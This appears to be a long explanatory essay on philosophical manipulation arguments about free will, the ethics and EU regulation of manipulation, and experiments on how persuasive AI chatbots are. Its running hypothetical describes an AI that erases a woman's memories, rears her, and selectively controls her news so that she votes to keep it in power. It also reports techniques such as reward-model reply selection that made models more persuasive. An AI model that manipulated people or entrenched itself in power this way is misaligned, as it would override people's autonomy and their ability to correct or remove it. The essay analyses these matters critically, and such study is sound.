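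Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin, among others, hold that responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Sally may have lost this ability, which would excuse her. But if the psychologists gave Chuck Sally's old values and he then did many charitable deeds, Nelkin would praise him. Many people think Chuck deserves no more credit for those deeds than Sally deserves blame for acting on the cruel values implanted in her, and Wolf and Nelkin's view cannot explain why.

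### Replies that the victim's mind was bypassed

Bypassing means changing someone's beliefs or values without going through her own capacity to assess and control them. The psychologists did this to Sally. In *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, De Marco (2022) explains how bypassing could distinguish her from ordinary people in a deterministic world. Earlier causes may determine how ordinary people assess their values, but these people still keep or change their values as a result of assessing them. The storm also bypassed Natalie's capacities, so a bypassing view can excuse her in the same way as Sally.

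Bypassing cannot always remove responsibility, because it probably happens to everyone in small ways. Mele imagines Carl, who has decided to eat no snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him an urge to snack. Carl could always resist, but he gives in about 5 percent of the time. He would have had similar urges anyway, and it seems odd to excuse him for eating a snack just because a message caused that particular urge.

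Mele therefore denies direct responsibility for an act only if all of these conditions hold:

- For years, the person's values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing, and she was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent bypassing, for which she was not responsible and to which she did not consent, suddenly and radically changed her values and made the act attractive.
- The change left her unable to do otherwise, or able to do otherwise only because of other values that the bypassing also implanted.

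The inability is the kind Martin Luther supposedly expressed with the words "Here I stand, I can do no other". A person can have it while thinking clearly, because it comes from her values, which leave only one option she could accept. Sally meets all the conditions, but Carl does not, because his values never changed radically.

Ernie is a problem for bypassing views because Diana finishes her work before he has a mind that could be bypassed, and he later uses his capacities as fully as anyone could. Bypassing theorists can accept that Ernie is responsible, as Fischer does, but they then have to take the hard line about him. McKenna thinks soft-line replies in general will lead to the hard line, because whatever condition a compatibilist adds, an opponent can usually rewrite the case so that the victim meets it.

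### Replies that another agent is in control

In other soft-line replies, the relevant difference is the manipulator's role. These replies work well for Ernie, because someone else planned what he does, while nobody planned the life of Bernie, his exact double from an ordinary zygote. But it is harder to excuse Natalie on these grounds, because no other agent changed her. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) compares several views of this kind.

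Gideon Yaffe's main example closely resembles Mara's case. Someone confines a child to a dark room to make him docile and unlikely ever to help overthrow a particular monarch. A second child suffers the same confinement and conditioning through misfortune. Yaffe thinks the captor takes away freedom in a way that misfortune does not, because the captor monitors the child's development. If the captive began to rebel, the captor would correct him, whereas the unlucky child would grow up differently. So fewer lives are open to the captive, even if the captor never has to intervene. Yaffe adds that a monarch who was too weak to control his own servants, and so couldn't prevent a rescue, would not undermine the captive's freedom.

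Continued monitoring cannot be the whole explanation. If the psychologists had died right after operating on Sally, she would seem no more responsible for killing George. Readiness to intervene doesn't seem to be enough either. In another example from Frankfurt, a neuroscientist monitors a man's brain and would force him to make a certain choice if necessary, but the man makes it on his own. Many philosophers think he is responsible, although he could not have chosen otherwise. De Marco and Cyr suggest that a view like Yaffe's should require the manipulator to actually intervene.

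Robyn Repko Waller holds that people deserve less praise or blame for an act if someone else effectively intended it and brought it about by intervening, unless they arranged the intervention themselves. This applies to Sally and Ernie, but also to a man who eats a chocolate bar because a friend suggests it. De Marco and Cyr object that Waller cannot explain why Ernie seems much less responsible than the man with the chocolate bar.

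Deery and Nahmias deny that anyone could plan a whole life with certainty, and in 2017 they proposed that people are free only if they are the source of what they do. On their account, the source of an act is the earlier cause that predicts it best, both when that cause varies and when circumstances do. If Ernie decided to act, then received a message that his sister had landed on Mars and was so proud that he forgot what he was about to do, his decision would fail to predict his behaviour. Diana would have foreseen the message and designed him differently, so her decision predicts what he does better than his own. No earlier decision predicts what Bernie does better than his own, so he is the source of what he does.

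This measure gives an odd result when a manipulator succeeds by luck. De Marco and Cyr imagine an untrained surgeon who tries to turn a kind woman named Nelida into a killer and happens to succeed. Most of his later patients die and others develop strange obsessions, so Nelida's own decision predicts the killing far better than his does. By this measure she is the source of the killing, even though she seems just as much a victim as Sally.

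Views that make responsibility depend on what the manipulator intended have a similar problem. Suppose another neighbour, Henry, sees Sally disposing of George's body, and she kills him too. The psychologists neither foresaw nor intended this, but Sally seems no more responsible for killing Henry than for killing George.

Some philosophers accept that being shaped by natural forces does not excuse people. Xiaofei Liu describes a version of Plum who grows up surrounded by random radio signals from a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals happen to give him his character and ways of reasoning, and he grows into an apparently ordinary man who kills White. Liu thinks this Plum is responsible because he is no different from anyone else in a deterministic world. De Marco replies that it depends on what the signals do. If they suddenly turned a man who could not even have wanted to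 kill into a killer, he would be excused under Mele's conditions, and most people never undergo such a change.

Kearns argues that compatibilists can reject the manipulation argument without settling which of these differences matters. If the manipulation helps to explain why Ernie is not free, people whom nobody has manipulated differ from him in a relevant way. If determinism alone explains it, examples without manipulation should be just as convincing. Kearns offers some such examples and thinks the people in them do not seem unfree.

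A possible answer to this is Spinoza's remark, which Pereboom cites, that people think themselves free because they are aware of their desires but ignorant of what causes them. The neuroscientists in Case 1 might only make such causes obvious, and people in examples without a manipulator might then seem freer without being so. But people would also react differently to the two kinds of example if manipulation really did matter, so Spinoza's remark does not settle the dispute.

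### Why undetermined choices do not avoid the problem

These cases trouble libertarians as well as compatibilists, as Paru's example shows. Her manipulators left her able only to kill one of her twin neighbours or fall unconscious. Nothing determined her decision to kill Peter, yet she seems no more responsible than Sally.

A libertarian might answer that Paru could not decide to spare both twins and so never had a real choice. But the philosopher King describes a variant in which the victim has good as well as bad alternatives. He also argues that any explanation of such cases is a problem for libertarians who use the manipulation argument. If manipulation itself removes Paru's responsibility, compatibilists can say the same about Sally. If Paru is not responsible because free people must be the ultimate source of their acts, libertarians are relying on a requirement that compatibilists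 already reject.

Original design is less of a problem for libertarians. De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed case in which someone plans a person's life from the beginning but leaves the person's choices undetermined. It is hard to describe such a person who has the alternatives libertarians want but still seems not responsible. Kearns imagines that every few seconds a random event might incapacitate Ernie, but this Ernie can only ever do what Diana planned or do nothing.

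### How ordinary people judge manipulation

The manipulation argument begins with people's reactions to the cases, so it matters which features they react to. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments with 480 American participants each. Each participant read one of six stories in which something or someone triggers a second party's action, which then causes a death.

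In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill, so he jumps up and knocks the table into a man named Cedric, who falls and dies. In another version, the tourist drops a nut instead, knowing that the businessman would rather kill Cedric than be scalded by the splashing coffee. In a third, a pigeon drops the nut by accident.

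Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the businessman was morally responsible, acted of his own free will, deserved blame and caused the death. The researchers averaged the answers into one score, with 4 as neutral. The table gives the scores for second parties who killed on purpose in the experiments where the first party's behaviour made a difference.

| Experiment | Less manipulative version | Score | More manipulative version | Score |
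|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An animal, object or robot triggers the killing | 5.74 | A manipulator bypasses the killer's mind | 3.52 |
| 5 | Someone foresees the killer's action but does not intend it | 5.83 | Someone intends the action but not the death | 5.47 |
| 6 | Someone intends the action but not the death | 5.44 | Someone intends the death too | 4.87 |
| 7 | A manipulator alters the killer's surroundings | 5.42 | A manipulator bypasses the killer's mind | 3.63 |

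In the other three experiments, the second party's score did not change significantly when the first party was merely human, acted intentionally, or foresaw what the second party would do. Experiment 7 is the most relevant to Mara because a manipulator wants the death in both versions. The killer's average free will rating was 5.23 when the manipulator altered his surroundings and 2.78 when the manipulator bypassed his mind.

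Murray and Lombrozo also checked whether people simply divide responsibility between everyone with the same aim. They found some sign of this, because a killer's intention could also lower the manipulator's score, even though the killer had no influence over the manipulator. But in the experiments with bypassing, the manipulator affected the killer's score much more than the killer affected the manipulator's. Since determinism does not involve bypassing, they conclude that most people would see a relevant difference between these victims of manipulation and ordinary people in a deterministic world.

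De Marco and Cyr question the comparison between the drug and pigeon versions. The drug gives a presumably normal man a wish to kill, whereas the man in the pigeon version was already willing to kill to avoid being scalded. Participants may therefore have reacted to how much the killer changed. The same doubt applies to Experiment 7, where the man whose surroundings the tourist altered also preferred killing to being scalded. A fairer test would change the same man equally in both versions, with a drug in one and through years of careful upbringing in the other.

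Such an upbringing would be a much deeper influence than a nut in a cup of coffee, so the experiments cannot show whether people would treat Mara's settlement like altered surroundings or like a drug. Feltz's 2013 study of Pereboom's four cases is closer to this question because one of the cases is cultural training. Murray and Lombrozo report that his participants judged free will, responsibility and blame differently across all four cases. A brain tumour also excused people less than an intentional manipulator did. Both results suggest that ordinary people do not accept Pereboom's claim that the cases are relevantly the same, although people could be mistaken about this.

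The participants in these studies knew about the manipulation, unlike the observers at Mara's polling station. If those observers learned about the erasure and the settlement, many would probably stop regarding her vote as free. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible when the AI can keep its methods secret.

### What each position implies about Mara

In the philosophers' cases, the victim usually knows enough to make an informed decision, and Mele says explicitly that Ernie does. Mara may not, because the AI selects her news. If it plunders the country and she never hears about it, even a compatibilist who thinks Ernie is responsible could excuse her for supporting the AI. Sripada's research, which Murray and Lombrozo summarise, suggests that ordinary people care about this too. His participants seemed to excuse a manipulated killer partly because they thought the manipulator had distorted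 the killer's information.

On Frankfurt's view, Mara is responsible for her vote if she endorses the desires behind it, whoever put them there. McKenna's argument supports the weaker conclusion that her upbringing does not clearly make her unfree. Fischer could accept that she is responsible and still hold that the AI has taken away her autonomy.

For Wolf and Nelkin, it would matter whether the AI governs well. If it does, and Mara can see why, she may deserve credit for voting yes. If it governs badly and has made her unable to recognise this, she would not deserve blame. On most of the other positions, how well the AI governs does not affect whether she is free.

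Mara does not meet Mele's conditions for losing responsibility. She distrusted the AI for eight years, but her values did not necessarily rule out ever wanting to vote for it. The erasure happened fifteen years before the vote, so it was not very recent, and her new values developed gradually. She might still not be responsible, because these conditions describe only one way of losing responsibility. If the AI had instead implanted devotion to itself on the night before the referendum, her case would look much more like Sally's. A bypassing theorist might add that the AI's selection of evidence prevented her from assessing her values properly, but would then need to explain how this differs from an ordinary sheltered childhood.

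The strongest reason to call Mara's vote unfree comes from views on which control by another agent can make a choice unfree. The AI chose the outcome, intervened to produce it, and could correct her whenever she began to have doubts, like the captor in Yaffe's example. On these views, however, her freedom may depend on the AI's skill. If the AI succeeds nine times in ten, her decision predicts the mark on her ballot much better than the AI's plan does, because people rarely tick a box they have decided against. By Deery and Nahmias's measure, she would then probably be the source of her vote. An AI that could reliably have produced either answer would be more likely to count as the source.

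A libertarian who requires only that a choice be undetermined could count Mara's vote as free if she might have voted no given the same past and the same laws of nature. In this respect she is better off than Paru, because an honest ballot lets her refuse. Kane would require more, because the AI created Mara's purposes just as the planners in Walden Two created the residents' purposes. Pereboom would say that no voter, including Mara, is free in the sense that makes people deserve blame.

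Whether Mara deserves blame is also separate from whether the AI would be entitled to blame her. Patrick Todd imagines a God who designs a deterministic world, knowing that Ernie will commit murder in it, and then blames Ernie. Todd argues that God has no standing to blame him, and that the best explanation is that Ernie is not blameworthy. King objects that if this were the explanation, nobody else could blame Ernie either, yet it seems especially wrong for God to do so. If the AI ruined the country and then told Mara that she had voted for it, the AI would have no right to reproach her, though her neighbours might have some.

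## How manipulation differs from persuasion, teaching and coercion

The AI may have wronged Mara even if her vote was free, and many people would say it manipulated her. In the free will debate, "manipulation" usually means reprogramming most of someone's mind, as the psychologists did to Sally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls this global manipulation. Ordinary manipulation includes guilt trips, charm, nagging and making people doubt their own judgement. The AI would need some unknown technology to erase Mara's memories, but it could raise her afterwards using only ordinary tactics.

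The definition of manipulation matters in practice because a law against manipulative AI applies only to what the definition covers. But a definition that covers every upbringing is too broad, since calling Mara's upbringing manipulative would then hardly be a criticism.

### Coercion, deception and nudges

Manipulation is usually distinguished from coercion and from rational persuasion, which offers evidence and reasons that the person can examine and reject. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of coercion from the philosopher Allen Wood, for whom it means leaving someone only one acceptable choice. A man who hands his wallet to an armed robber is reasoning well, but the robber has made every alternative worse. If Mara tried to leave the settlement and found the gate locked, the AI would be restricting her options in a similar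 way. Nobody coerces her at the polling station, because she can safely mark either box.

Deception means trying to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false. It does not require false statements. Someone who thinks flying is safe but wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell her about real recent crashes so that she concludes flying is dangerous. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since a manipulator can also influence someone's emotions or habits without causing any false belief.

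A nudge is a deliberate, subtle and non-coercive change in how a choice is presented, intended to help people choose better. For example, patients seem more likely to accept an operation if the surgeon says that 90 percent survive it than if she says that 10 percent die. Philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative. Printing "yes" first on Mara's ballot would be a similar influence, but it would be a nudge in this sense only if the AI meant it to help her.

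Some influence is neither rational persuasion nor coercion but still does not seem manipulative. A health ministry's photograph of a diseased lung may tell a smoker nothing new, but few people would call it manipulative. Philosophers have therefore tried to identify more specifically what manipulators do.

### What makes influence manipulative

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as people imagine. The definition is harder to apply to a teenager who nags her father for a new phone. Many people would call the nagging manipulative, although he notices it and knows what it is for. The teenager doesn't hide her intentions either, so her case is also a problem for some philosophers' view that manipulators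 hide their intentions rather than their influence.

Robert Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or too much attention to something unimportant. The definition fits Iago, who manipulates Othello by tricking him into false beliefs and baseless jealousy. Peer pressure fits less easily, because a boy who smokes to avoid his friends' scorn may be right about both the cigarettes and the scorn. Noggle answers that the boy acts against his own better judgement, which is also a mistake. But if the boy thinks that keeping his friends is worth a cigarette, it is unclear what mistake he has made.

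Philosophers who take this approach also disagree about whether to judge what counts as a mistake by the influencer's own standards or by the facts. If an AI sincerely but wrongly believed it governed well and taught Mara the same, it would be manipulating her if judged by the facts, but not if judged by its own standards.

Michael Klenk (2022) defines manipulation as a careless kind of influence. On his account, manipulators choose a method without regard to whether it reveals any reason for the target to do what the manipulator wants. A charity would be manipulative if it put a crying child in its advertisement only because crying children raise donations, and never asked whether the picture told donors anything about its work. But the account also seems to cover a man who wears a good suit to a job interview because suits impress people, which is hardly manipulation.

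Moti Gorin argues that manipulators need not bypass or subvert their target's rationality. Suppose a man wants his aunt to sell some risky shares because he expects to inherit her money. He shows her accurate evidence of the risk, she assesses it competently, and she sells. If the shares had been safe, he would have shown her forged evidence instead. The aunt responded well to good reasons, but her nephew's influence did not depend on them. Gorin's 2018 definition of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" covers the nephew. It also seems to cover a barrister who gives a jury sound arguments but would have argued the opposite for a different client. Few people would say she manipulates the jury, perhaps because everyone in court knows her role.

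Each definition of manipulation seems to include too much or too little, and some philosophers conclude that there is no exact definition. Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks influence can only be more or less like typical manipulation, in which one person operates another like a machine. Typical features include exploiting someone's weaknesses, hiding what one is doing and causing effects the person does not want. By this standard, Mara's upbringing is close to a typical case, even if no single feature proves that it is manipulation.

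### Definitions made for AI

Researchers who want to test AI systems for manipulation need a definition that lets them measure it. Carroll and colleagues identify four elements a definition might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. This incentive is not enough to produce manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. It is not strictly necessary either, because a system with random settings has a tiny chance of manipulating someone by accident.

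Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. They leave open what the person has to know. Most people who use AI know that they are using it but not how it was trained or how it chooses its answers. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman's *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adds that covertness is a useful sign of manipulation, but that relying on it would miss guilt trips, which the victim usually notices.

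To judge whether the AI harmed Mara, we have to compare her with how she would otherwise have turned out, which is hard to say. We could compare her with the woman she was at forty-one, but people change in fifteen years anyway, often for the better. If we instead imagine that the AI had left her alone, she would still have lived under its government and with its news. Either comparison involves a political judgement about which changes are bad.

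Leaving harm out of the definition can make it too broad. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a system that selects mathematics exercises is supposed to change what students believe. Students can also ask for this kind of influence.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It treats this process as always harmful to the person, even if the manipulation fails, and treats the outcome as a further harm only if the manipulation changes what she believes or does in a way that is against her interests.

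The distinction helps separate two complaints about Mara's vote. If the AI plunders the country, she has suffered both kinds of harm. If it governs very well, her vote may have served her interests, and the remaining complaint is about how the AI obtained it. Massimo Renzo describes a similar wrong, in which the manipulator gets people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

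That complaint need not be decisive. Suppose an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Many philosophers would say this is justified, although getting the information honestly would have been better. This defence is weak in Mara's case, because an AI that governed very well could have shown her its record and let her judge it.

### Whether an AI can have the necessary intention

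Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's fuller definition of manipulation requires intentional influence, according to Carroll and colleagues. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) points out that Noggle's does too. Gorin and Google DeepMind both use the word "deliberately". Klenk requires only that the manipulator disregard whether the method reveals reasons. The philosopher Marcia Baron also thinks people can manipulate without meaning to, if they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it.

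Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition does not require conscious experience, which an AI may lack. They stress that it implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not excuse its designers.

A stricter test by Henry Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, draws on criminal law. Under it, a system intends a result if it had other options, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Mara's AI could have raised her differently, expected her upbringing to make her vote yes, and stays in office if enough people vote yes. It can also see the vote total, so it clearly intends to win the referendum. The secret ballot prevents it from seeing Mara's vote, so whether it intends her vote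 depends on whether hearing what she tells her friends about it counts as observing it.

The hypothetical stipulates the AI's plan, but investigators would have to find out what a real system planned, and language models do not contain a readable list of their goals and expectations. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI may represent the world in concepts unlike human ones, so its planning might not look like an attempt to change anybody's mind even if that is the result. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes inferring intention from the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or from foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects are the most useful evidence when a system acts independently of its designers, but relying on them makes the test closer to one of negligence than of intention. Klenk's condition may be the easiest for an AI to meet, because a system that selects messages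 only by how well they work disregards people's reasons by design. One could object, however, that a system can be careless about reasons only if it is able to care about them.

### The European Union's prohibition

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulation by AI and has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on it two days later. These are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the German regulator's page on the subject, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. The prohibition applies only if all of these conditions hold:

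- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That behaviour causes significant harm to the person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

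The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines effectively add a fifth condition, a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

Subliminal techniques use stimuli too brief or faint to notice, such as words flashed during a video. The Commission includes those that shape a person's values and opinions, as well as those that affect single decisions, which matters for a case like Mara's. Purposefully manipulative techniques exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances that make people easier to influence. The prohibition also applies when people notice the influence but cannot resist it, so it is wider than a ban on hidden influence.

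Despite the word "purposefully", the prohibition can apply even if the company that supplies or uses the system did not intend to manipulate anyone. The company can escape the prohibition if the effect was incidental and it took suitable precautions. A chatbot that makes up facts also does not break the rule if its provider has warned users that this can happen.

The third condition separates distortion from lawful persuasion. The law firm Wiggin lists several considerations that help to tell the two apart, including how transparent the system is, whether its design undermines autonomy, and whether the user consented. An AI that appeals to people's emotions can be lawful if it is open about what it does and gives accurate information.

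Harm may be the hardest condition to apply to Mara. The guidelines describe physical, psychological and financial harm. If she helps keep a plunderer in office, the financial harm could be enormous, but her single vote may make no difference, and a court would probably have to consider the residents as a group. If the AI governs well, her vote may cause none of these harms. The guidelines do not clearly cover losing the ability to choose one's government. The Future of Privacy Forum says that profiling for political advertising could affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm. The harm must also result from the distorted behaviour, so the fifteen years Mara lost would not count by themselves, though confining her would presumably break other laws.

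National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, enforce the prohibition. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* gives the maximum fine for companies as 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission thinks authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the penalties are so severe. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies. In Mara's country the AI runs the government, so it would probably control the authority meant to investigate it. The prohibition could help stop an AI from reaching that position but would be of little use afterwards.

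### Four ways to rear Mara

The definitions disagree most when the AI rears Mara without lying to her. It could use any of these methods:

- **Lies.** Her schoolbooks say that a flood destroyed the hospital and that the AI's opponents are murderers.
- **Selected truths.** Everything she reads is accurate. She learns that crime has fallen and never hears about the hospital.
- **Open indoctrination.** On the first day, her teachers announce that the lessons are meant to make her loyal to the AI. She recites a pledge every morning.
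- **One trusted voice.** The library contains everything, including the AI's fiercest critics, but Mara relies on a wise companion to help her interpret it. The companion works for the AI.

The table shows whether each method counts as manipulation under four of the accounts. The last column covers only the technique, but the European prohibition also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm.

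| Method | Hidden influence | Induced mistake | Disregard for reasons (Klenk, Gorin) | Prohibited technique in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selected truths | Yes | If they give a false picture | Yes | Probably |
| Open indoctrination | No | If her loyalty is unwarranted | Yes | If she cannot resist it |
| One trusted voice | If the companion hides its aim | If she trusts it too much | Yes | If it deceives her or exploits her trust |

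If the AI is plundering the country, the selected truths it teaches Mara are like the stories about plane crashes, because they lead her to a conclusion that the AI knows is false. If it governs well, the same lessons may leave her with a true belief. A defender of Noggle's account could still say that they direct her attention away from something relevant, such as the hospital. The influence is hidden in either case, because she could not easily discover what the AI had left out.

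Open indoctrination is not manipulation if manipulation is defined as hidden influence, even though it may be the most oppressive of the four. Carroll and colleagues would probably classify it as coercion, because Mara knows about it and never agreed to it. But after some years of pledges she might agree to it wholeheartedly. It would then look like persuasion by their test, unless her agreement has to come from values that the indoctrination did not produce. By Google DeepMind's definition, it would still be manipulation if the daily repetition worked by weakening her reasoning.

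The trusted companion is the hardest case, partly because it resembles how most people learn. Few voters read the budget themselves, and many rely on a newspaper or a well-informed friend. If the companion says that it works for the AI, summarises the critics fairly and admits when they are right, Mara may be receiving rational persuasion. But if it subtly understates every criticism, access to a full library will not protect her from manipulation.

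All four methods count as manipulation on Klenk's and Gorin's accounts because the AI's influence does not depend on whether Mara has good reason to approve of it. In the original story, the AI chose the yes vote before the rearing began, and Mara votes yes whether it governs well or plunders the country. If the AI used the companion only to explain its record, and accepted whatever Mara concluded, it would not be manipulating her on these accounts, but it would not be steering her either.

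### The objection that every child is reared without consent

Parents choose their children's food, friends, school and often religion, and infants don't agree to any of it. Many parents also hope for particular results, such as a daughter who keeps their religion. A defender of the AI could argue that if this is acceptable, so is the settlement, because it differs only in being more thorough.

One answer is that Mara was an adult whom the AI could have asked. An infant has no settled wishes for an upbringing to override, but Mara had opposed the AI for eight years and would surely have refused. The AI's excuse is that she was like a child, but it made her so by erasing her memories. This answer is convincing about Mara, but it does not apply to children born in the settlement, whom the AI could raise the same way without erasing anything.

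The objection also assumes that if some influence is unavoidable, deliberate influence is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in its discussion of nudges. Passengers on a crowded underground train cannot avoid bumping into each other. Jones uses this as cover to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes, to make him late for his interview. Jones is not excused because some bumping was unavoidable. Similarly, an AI is not entitled to choose how a child will one day vote just because something will shape every child.

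But parents also shape children deliberately, so a defence of ordinary upbringing has to explain which deliberate influence is legitimate. In *Moral Responsibility, Authenticity, and Education* (2008), Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers judge a child's first values by what they will allow her to become, rather than by whether they are already hers, because a small child has no values of her own with which to assess new ones. Instilling a value is compatible with authentic education if it does not prevent the child from later being morally responsible for what she does. Teaching a boy to be honest passes this test, but making him so terrified of disobedience that he can never question an order fails it.

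By this standard, lies and selected truths are bad education if they leave Mara too ignorant to be responsible for her vote, and so is open indoctrination if it makes her loyalty impossible to question. But an AI could meet this standard and still get the vote it wants. It could teach residents to reason well, let them question almost everything and make them responsible adults, while arranging their experiences so that nearly all of them approve of it. The standard protects residents' ability to answer for their choices, but it doesn't protect them from someone who has planned those choices.

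Joel Feinberg's essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) sets a more demanding standard. Feinberg argued that children have some rights "in trust", which they cannot use until they are adults but which others can violate earlier. For example, parents who never let a daughter learn to read rule out many careers before she is old enough to consider them. He discussed the Amish parents who won a 1972 United States Supreme Court case allowing them to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The parents sincerely wanted to pass on their way of life, but less schooling could make it harder for the children to choose a different one.

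No upbringing can keep every option open. Years of violin practice leave less time for football, and a child raised without religion may find it hard to acquire one later. Feinberg also recognised a circularity in his argument, because the upbringing is supposed to respect what the adult will want but partly determines it. He answered that children have temperaments and inclinations from early on and increasingly help to shape themselves, so parents can respond to the person already emerging.

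An AI could turn this standard to its advantage by counting options. Residents of the settlement might become surgeons, violinists or monks, and have far more careers open to them than Mara had as a bus driver. The only option the AI needs to close is removing it from power. A defender of Feinberg would have to say that some options matter more than others, and that being able to reject whoever raised you is among the most important.

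Good parents and teachers can hope a child will share their values and still accept it if she does not. A father may be sad when his daughter leaves his church, but he does not secretly replace her friends until she returns. She will also encounter teachers, neighbours and books he did not choose, and she will eventually leave home. Mara's AI removes the friends who make her doubt, controls everyone else she meets and holds the vote before she has lived anywhere else. Even if its lessons were as truthful as a good school's, it would differ from a good teacher in how it responded when Mara began to disagree for good reasons.

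## What experiments show about AI and human beliefs

Researchers have measured how far a conversation with an AI changes people's opinions, in experiments with tens of thousands of volunteers. The results cover only a small part of what the AI does to Mara, since nobody could ethically raise people in a settlement to see how they vote.

Most of the experiments follow the same steps. People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchange text messages with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rate the statement again. A control group either has no conversation or chats about something unrelated. The effect, in percentage points, is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. For example, if people who talked to the AI average 60 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 10 points.

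### How far one conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The average effect across conditions was 9.4 points. Talking with an AI moved people more than reading its arguments did. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model had an effect 2.9 points larger.

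They also estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed with the AI's position.

People may hold more firmly to their choice of candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a coming election. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election, according to the website The Doctor Will See You Now. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. An AI arguing for Donald Trump moved Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The team ran similar experiments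 with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, and reports that the effects were larger than those usually seen with video advertisements.

### What makes an AI persuasive

In the British experiments, an AI's arguments became only slightly more persuasive when they were tailored to each person, although many people fear that an AI will study them to find the argument that works on them. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of tailoring, using details such as people's age, party and own explanation of their view. Together these added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

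Other researchers have found larger benefits from tailoring. Akbulut and colleagues cite Matz and colleagues (2024), who found that messages an AI had matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than general ones. The disagreement may arise partly because researchers define tailoring differently. We can't learn much from either result about Mara's AI, which could draw on fifteen years of watching her instead of a questionnaire.

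Facts, or statements that looked like facts, made more difference. The British team gave the models one of eight strategies at random. Models with instructions to provide facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models that had instructions only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to people's moral values worked less well than giving no particular strategy. So did deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners ask people about their own experiences and listen without judging. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Lin and colleagues' results point the same way, since their chatbot's factual arguments worked better than discussion of the candidates' personalities, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

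A model's size mattered too, but less than its post-training, the later stage when developers adjust its behavior. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computation would add 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different post-training differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers then trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that freely available models achieved without it. A model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so an AI would not need to be the most capable system in the world to be among the most persuasive. The same method added only 0.6 points on average to commercial models,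 perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice between them to matter.

### AI against trained persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared how persuasive leading AI models and several groups of people were. The comparison matters because an effect of ten points would be less remarkable if any competent person could produce it. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 conversations without being told whether their partner was human or AI.

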